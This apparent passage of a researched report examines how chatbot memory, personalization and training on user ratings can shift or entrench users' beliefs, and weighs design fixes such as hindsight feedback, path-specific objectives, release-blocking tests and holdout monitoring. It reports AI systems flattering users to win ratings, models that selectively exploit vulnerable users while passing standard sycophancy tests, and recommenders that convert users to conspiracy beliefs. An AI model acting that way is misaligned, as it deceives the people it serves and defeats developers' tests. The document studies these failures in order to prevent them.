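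Some evidence suggests that responding to what a person says matters more than having a profile of them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a conversation with an AI model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. In a conversation, a chatbot can answer the objection a person has just raised. But a conversation also takes longer and lets the chatbot make more claims, and the number of claims was closely related to persuasion, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from adapting to the person.

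Systems that adjust to one user's reactions exist, mostly as research projects, but they learn from approval or corrections, not from measured beliefs. None of the trials described here included a chatbot that changed its approach to a person across sessions based on how that person's beliefs had changed. The memory-based chatbots in the two longer trials came closest, because their notes changed after each conversation. They had instructions to use what they remembered, but no score to maximize.

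### What the small effects could mean

The simplest explanation is that personalization matters little because the same claims persuade many readers. The evidence for this is strong for political arguments tailored using a fixed profile, where very large experiments using three different methods consistently found small effects. The four-week trial suggests that memory also matters little, at least for how much people like a chatbot and how they feel, since participants could hardly have missed that the chatbot remembered them.

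The trials may also have been too short or measured the wrong thing. *Talk2AI* (2026), which describes a dataset of repeated conversations with AI, notes that existing studies often measure attitudes immediately after a single exposure. A small effect per chat could matter if it accumulates. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a chat with GPT‑4o remained after a month. If 40 percent remains after a month and the effect fades at a constant rate, about 97 percent remains from one day to the next. Personalization that added 0.43 points in every daily chat would then add about 8 points after four weeks.

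That calculation assumes the twentieth chat works as well as the first, which is unlikely if the chatbot repeats itself. Effects may also fade faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that conversations with AI moved opinions by 12.9 points at first, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Still, the two possibilities lead to different predictions. Kirk and colleagues estimated memory's effect on how friend-like the chatbot seemed, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. If their unpublished results on opinions are similarly precise, they could reveal an effect of 8 points but not one of half a point.

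A more serious gap is that persuasion experiments measure movement toward a position the researchers chose. An ordinary assistant has no assigned position, and several models are more likely to agree with a user when they have notes about that user. The main effect may therefore be to keep people's beliefs from changing. Suppose two people half believe in the supplement. One uses a chatbot with memory that keeps mentioning it as a treatment, and still half believes in it six months later. The other uses one without memory, hears nothing more about the supplement and loses interest. A before-and-after comparison of the first person would show no effect, even though memory sustained the belief.

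An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. If memory strengthened a false belief by 20 points in 2 percent of users and did nothing to the rest, the average would rise by 0.4 points, about the same as the effect of personalization on political opinions. Such a group would be very hard to detect in a trial of a thousand people, but on a popular chatbot it would include millions of users.

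In a better test, researchers would let people bring their own concerns, first record how strongly they believe specific claims, switch the chatbot's memory on or off at random, and ask about the same claims months later. Testing adaptive steering would be harder to justify, because researchers would have to build a chatbot that tries to change someone's beliefs for weeks. They could limit the risk by using it only to correct well-established misconceptions and by telling participants beforehand that it will try to change their minds.

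## Which design choices keep the loop open?

A feedback loop stops working when any one of its parts is missing, so developers can keep it open without entirely giving up memory, ratings and personalization. They can limit what information the system receives about a user's beliefs, what training rewards, how users' reactions reach the next version, or how much a reply depends on the user's opinions. Each choice makes the chatbot somewhat less useful, and most leave another way for the loop to close. The loop inside a single chat is the hardest to break, since the model needs the user's earlier messages to interpret the next one.

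### Observation: what the chatbot can see

A chat fully without memory breaks two links. Notes from earlier chats do not reach the model, and nothing from this chat reaches later ones. The main assistants offer settings that sound alike but break different links, as OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* and the help pages of Anthropic and Google show for late 2026:

| Setting | Does it use earlier notes or chats? | Can later chats draw on it? |
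|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, unpersonalized | No | Only if the user saves it |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, personalized | Yes | Only if the user saves it |
| Claude chat with memory off | No | Yes, through a search of past chats |
| Gemini chat with personalization off | No | Yes |

When OpenAI introduced memory, it promised in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that temporary chats "won't use memory". In late August, Zahn (2026) reported in *ChatGPT* that they now can use it. Someone who remembers the old rule might open a temporary chat for a fresh opinion on their herbal supplement, choose the personalized version, and get a reply based on the old note.

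A chatbot without memory makes people repeat themselves. It can also miss a worsening pattern, because it has access only to the current chat and cannot detect that a user has grown more suspicious every week. Partly for this reason, OpenAI lets ChatGPT use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even with memory off.

A less drastic choice is to confine notes to one task. With OpenAI's project-only memory, chats inside a project and chats outside it cannot draw on each other. Claude also keeps separate notes for each project, but by default it combines them with the user's general notes. Separation keeps a belief about migraines out of a work project, but it doesn't help someone whose project is about their own health.

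Developers can also restrict what the notes record. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, used a language model to sort 12,112 notes from 766 ChatGPT users. About 65 percent held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the person works, so a memory limited to such notes would keep much of its value. The rule is hard to write because it has to separate how someone wants to be helped from what they think is true, and many sentences contain both. For example, the psychological notes that Dash and colleagues counted include wishes as well as beliefs, and a ban on all of them would probably also remove "prefers short answers."

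Exclusion rules also fail at times. When Dash and colleagues did their study, OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT would not store sensitive information, such as health or religion, unless the user asked. Yet about 7 percent of the notes contained information in the categories European law protects most strictly, and 54 percent of participants had at least one such note. These figures are approximate because the model that labeled the notes agreed with human annotators only 74 percent of the time. They still show how a low failure rate per note can affect most users as notes accumulate.

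Claude doesn't save information about health, politics or religious beliefs unless the user opts in, so it may suggest recipes without accounting for a gluten allergy, to use Anthropic's example. If the user does opt in, Claude displays a notice each time it saves something on a sensitive topic, so the user can catch an entry such as "supplement prevents migraines" on the day Claude writes it.

Letting users inspect a chatbot's notes about them helps only if the display is complete. Claude lists everything it remembers, grouped by topic, and users can edit or delete each entry. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to a fact without deleting its source. To remove a saved detail completely, a user must delete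 the note, the chat where it first came up, and any file or connected app that contains it.

Few people change their chatbot's memory or training settings. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 chatbot users in Britain and found that 7 percent had opted out of having their chats used for training. In a small experiment in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), none of the ten participants looked for the memory or training switches while working on their tasks. When a panel displayed the switches, eight participants explored them and five used at least one. Many people do not realize what there is to switch off. Most participants in *AI Never Forgets* were unpleasantly surprised to learn what ChatGPT had remembered about them.

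Defaults therefore matter more than controls, and the defaults have moved toward more memory. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in September 2025 that Claude's memory was off unless users turned it on. It is now on by default for individual users and for each member of most business organizations created since October 31, 2026.

European data protection law requires some of these choices. It gives people the right to a copy of their personal data and, in certain circumstances, to its erasure. It also restricts the processing of data about health, political opinions and religious beliefs, with explicit consent as one of the exceptions. A chatbot's note that a user's colleague is plotting against them is outside those categories. Deleting a note can break the memory loop for one person. However, Malki and colleagues explain that even after a company deletes a chat from its records, traces may persist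 in a model trained on that chat until the company retrains the model from scratch.

### Objective: what training rewards

A developer can learn from ratings without training the chatbot to raise its predicted number of thumbs-up. Employees can read conversations that users rated thumbs-down, work out what went wrong, and write a test or a corrected example. In the Claude data that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, this method would have found many cases in which people regretted acting on the chatbot's advice. It would have missed people who had only adopted a false belief and were pleased about it, so employees would also need to read a sample of highly rated chats.

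With this arrangement, the model adapts more slowly and less precisely to what users like. The arrangement also fails if managers judge the team by its share of thumbs-down ratings, because employees would then adjust the model themselves to reduce that share.

Capping the weight on ratings, as Meta did, preserves more of their value, but a cap that is safe for the typical user may not be safe for everyone. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, the honest reply led by 0.2 on the primary signal and the flattering one by 0.4 on predicted thumbs-up, so any weight below 0.5 favored the honest reply. If the conversation shows that a particular user cannot bear criticism, and the flattering reply's predicted lead rises to 0.9, that threshold falls to about 0.22. A cap of 0.3 would then reward honesty toward most users but flattery toward this one, the selective behavior that Williams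 and colleagues found.

A more ambitious change is to ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the fact that people who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort the guess. In simplified form, suppose that a reply y leads the user to take an action a, whose value U depends on facts s that the user does not know:

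immediate rating = Σ b(s | y) × U(a, s)

hindsight rating = Σ w(s) × U(a, s)

Here b is what the user believes after reading the reply, and w is an estimate of the facts that does not depend on the reply. Exaggeration can raise the first rating by changing b, but it cannot change w.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0. If a false assurance makes the shopper 90 percent sure that a set has 8K, they buy it and expect a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The set lacks 8K, so the real value is −1. Had they been told the truth, they would have bought nothing, for a value of 0. The lie would therefore get a higher immediate rating than the truth but a lower rating in hindsight.

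Waiting for real consequences is slow, and exposing people to bad ones on purpose would be unethical, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate them. The simulator can make mistakes, but as long as it does not see the chatbot's reply, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the facts. They trained small Llama models as shopping assistants in this way and trained others on immediate ratings, with language models playing the customers. Then 200 people tried the assistants:

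| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Users made much better decisions, and their immediate satisfaction barely fell. The effect on general sycophancy was small. On a standard test where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667.

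Anyone can look up a screen's resolution after buying it, but many consequences are less clear. Migraines often fade on their own, so a user who took the supplement may honestly report a month later that the chatbot was right. Real hindsight would then reward the false claim. Simulated hindsight would avoid this only if the simulator had accurate information about the supplement. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture situations that unfold over many stages, as most family disputes do.

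### Two earlier proposals

In April 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, two groups proposed changing the objective of recommender systems so that it would not reward changing the user. Both groups worked on feeds of posts or articles and tested their ideas on simulated people.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted developers to predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. They trained a model on records of what people had seen and chosen, and used it to simulate how preferences would develop. Since nobody can list all the harmful changes, they defined a few that seemed safe and penalized departures from them. The objective adds up how much an item x would appeal to three versions of the same person:

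r(x, uₜ) + r(x, u₀) + r(x, uₜ*)

The first term uses the person's current preferences, the second uses their preferences at the start, and the third uses the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. Making someone enthusiastic about conspiracy videos raises the first term but lowers the other two.

In the simulation, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on the first term and 6.33 on the sum. The penalized version scored 5.28 and 16.05. Its higher sum is unsurprising because it was trained to increase the sum, but the simulated users' preferences also stayed visibly closer to where they would otherwise have gone. Engagement fell by about 30 percent, a large loss for a company that sells advertising. The penalty can also block welcome changes, and Carroll and colleagues warn against a system that actively tries to keep people's preferences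 static.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* when it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. An ordinary objective counts all the reward an action leads to, including later approval gained by changing the person's beliefs. A path-specific objective leaves out reward gained that way by scoring each action as though the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behavior.

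In one test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a bystander blocks the shortcut. An ordinary agent pushes the bystander into a river and collects 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way and collects 1 point, because its score is calculated as if the bystander were still on the path. But if the bystander falls in by accident, this agent takes the shortcut.

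The same thing happens with the doubtful supplement user from the earlier example, for whom endorsing earned 7.21 approvals over ten sessions and informing earned 6. A path-specific objective scores every session as if the user still had doubts, so endorsing earns 5 and informing scores higher. The method removes the reward for convincing users but still rewards agreeing with them, so if the user is already convinced at the start, endorsing earns 9 and informing earns 6.

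A path-specific objective also does not prevent accidental influence. In a simulated news service, it slowed the change in users' interests with little loss of accuracy. Yet even random recommendations changed those interests somewhat, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to influence users is enough only where side effects are unlikely to be harmful. That condition probably fails for a chatbot that already tends to agree. The method also requires some way of observing or forecasting beliefs, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is hard.

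Later work made the problem look harder. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked which preferences a system should serve when it can change them. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing them loses the system 100 points at first and earns it 100 at every later step, so a system that maximizes the total of Bob's reactions over three or more steps converts him. Judging by Bob's initial preferences prevents this, but if he starts out as a believer, the system shows him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing.

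Neither OpenAI nor Meta lists a preference-shift penalty or a path-specific objective in the accounts of chatbot training described earlier. Hindsight feedback is easier to adopt than either, because it changes the timing of people's ratings and does not require a model of how their minds develop.

### Update: how reactions reach the next version

Slow releases give people time to examine a model before it reaches everyone, but a delay by itself only slows the loop. The sycophantic GPT‑4o update of April 2025 was released after it had passed a review. A test can break the loop if failing it stops the release.

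OpenAI committed to such tests after the rollback. Until then, its launch-blocking tests had dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and it had used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. In May 2025, it promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." It also said it would add sycophancy tests and, for some releases, a trial phase for volunteers.

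OpenAI's promise is voluntary, and the company decides what counts as failure. The European AI Act's provision on feedback loops covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release, a category that normally excludes general-purpose chatbots.

Tests that can block a release delay improvements and catch only the problems they measure. The models that Williams and colleagues trained to exploit a small minority passed standard sycophancy tests, so a useful test would have to include long conversations with simulated users who are lonely, suspicious or eager for praise. Continuous learning does let developers correct a fault within hours of noticing it. Companies with slow releases can keep most of that advantage by preparing a quick way to restore the previous version.

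Memory bypasses this review. A chatbot can save a note in the morning and use it in a reply that afternoon, before any employee has seen it. The nearest equivalent of a reviewed release would be to ask the user before saving anything. In the chats that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT saved a note for about one message in eleven, so asking each time would soon become tiresome, and people would probably start clicking "yes" without reading. Asking only about notes that state a belief would interrupt less often. *What should AI forget?* (2026) tests a design in which people mark what a chatbot should not save, and measures how much mental effort this takes and whether they trust the result.

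### Action: the same facts for every user

A chatbot can remember someone's opinion and adapt its wording, length and examples to them, but still give them the same facts as everyone else, such as the evidence on whether a supplement prevents migraines. In the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, this would mean that the chance of the next message supporting a false view no longer rises with the user's confidence in it. Giving everyone the same facts is the only choice that could also weaken the loop within a single chat, if the model does so even when the user has just typed an opinion.

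Developers can test whether a chatbot selects facts to suit the user's opinion by asking it the same question with different profiles. One profile says the user believes in the supplement, another says the user doubts it, and a third is empty. Each version needs many repetitions because a model's answers vary. Suppose the finding that trials showed little effect appears in nine of ten replies to the doubter but only four of ten to the believer. Every sentence in those replies may be true, but the choice of facts depends on the user's opinion. A test that checked only for false statements would miss this, and selected true statements were enough to cause spirals in the simulation.

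The two opposed profiles matter because comparing either one with the empty profile can mislead. Jain and colleagues found that some models became more agreeable even when given artificial conversations that contained nothing about the user. Comparing the believer's profile with the doubter's isolates the effect of the user's opinion.

Real user histories are messier than invented profiles. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) argues that tests of a bare model miss how personalization changes its behavior. In its experiment, ChatGPT users ran test questions from their own accounts with memory on. In Jain and colleagues' study, students compared explanations written with and without their history, and about half the time they judged that one reflected their views more than the other. Gemini users can make a similar comparison by regenerating a personalized reply without personalization.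 This is a useful check for users who think to try it, but a single pair of replies may differ by chance.

The rule has to allow for people's circumstances. A pregnant user needs different information about a migraine drug than other users do, and a chatbot that ignored the pregnancy would be dangerous. Developers therefore have to distinguish circumstances from opinions, but a note such as "the supplement controls the user's migraines" looks like a circumstance when it actually records an opinion. A chatbot can also pass the test by telling everyone the same falsehood. Giving everyone the same reply opens the loop, but developers still have to test accuracy separately.

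### Monitoring: measuring beliefs without training on them

Any of these choices can fail without showing up in ratings or usage. To find out whether a feature changes beliefs, a company can leave memory or personalization off for a random sample of users, called a holdout group, for several months. Researchers ask these users and a comparison group how strongly they believe specific claims, at the start and again later.

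Companies could run much larger trials than the four-week one by Kirk and colleagues, and they may have to. In the earlier example, memory affected only 2 percent of users and raised the average by 0.4 points. If people's answers typically vary by 25 points, a trial would need about 61,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Most universities couldn't run a trial that large, but it would involve only a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Researchers should also compare how many people in each group changed their answers by a large amount, since a few large changes are easier to detect in that count than in an average.

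Holdouts have drawbacks. Some users lose a feature they would have liked, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who ignore them. Comparing users with and without memory also can't measure the effect of training on ratings, because both groups talk to the same model. Measuring that effect would require giving another random group a second model trained without user ratings.

A company that measures users' beliefs may be tempted to train its chatbot on those measurements. Suppose it rewards the chatbot whenever fewer users believe in the supplement. The chatbot then gets the same reward whether it changes minds with good evidence, ridicule or an invented story about side effects. Persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason for concern, because the share of accurate claims fell slightly when the researchers selected replies by predicted belief change.

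Someone would also have to decide which beliefs to reward. Farquhar and colleagues argue that it may be unethical to build any ranking of people's political views into a system. Rewarding a chatbot for leaving users' beliefs unchanged would not solve this problem, because it would penalize the chatbot for teaching them anything.

Choosing which model to release by its survey results raises the same problem more slowly. If twenty candidate models have the same effect on beliefs, the one with the best result will look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is, by luck. Over many rounds, selection would also favor models that do well on the claims in the survey, regardless of their effect on other beliefs.

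Belief measurements are safer when used as an alarm. The company decides in advance how large a shift will trigger an investigation, changes the questions regularly, and withholds the answers from the team that trains the model. An alarm can still lead to a change in the product, so the loop is not completely open. But that change depends on people who can find out why beliefs shifted and switch off a feature without training its replacement to shift beliefs back.
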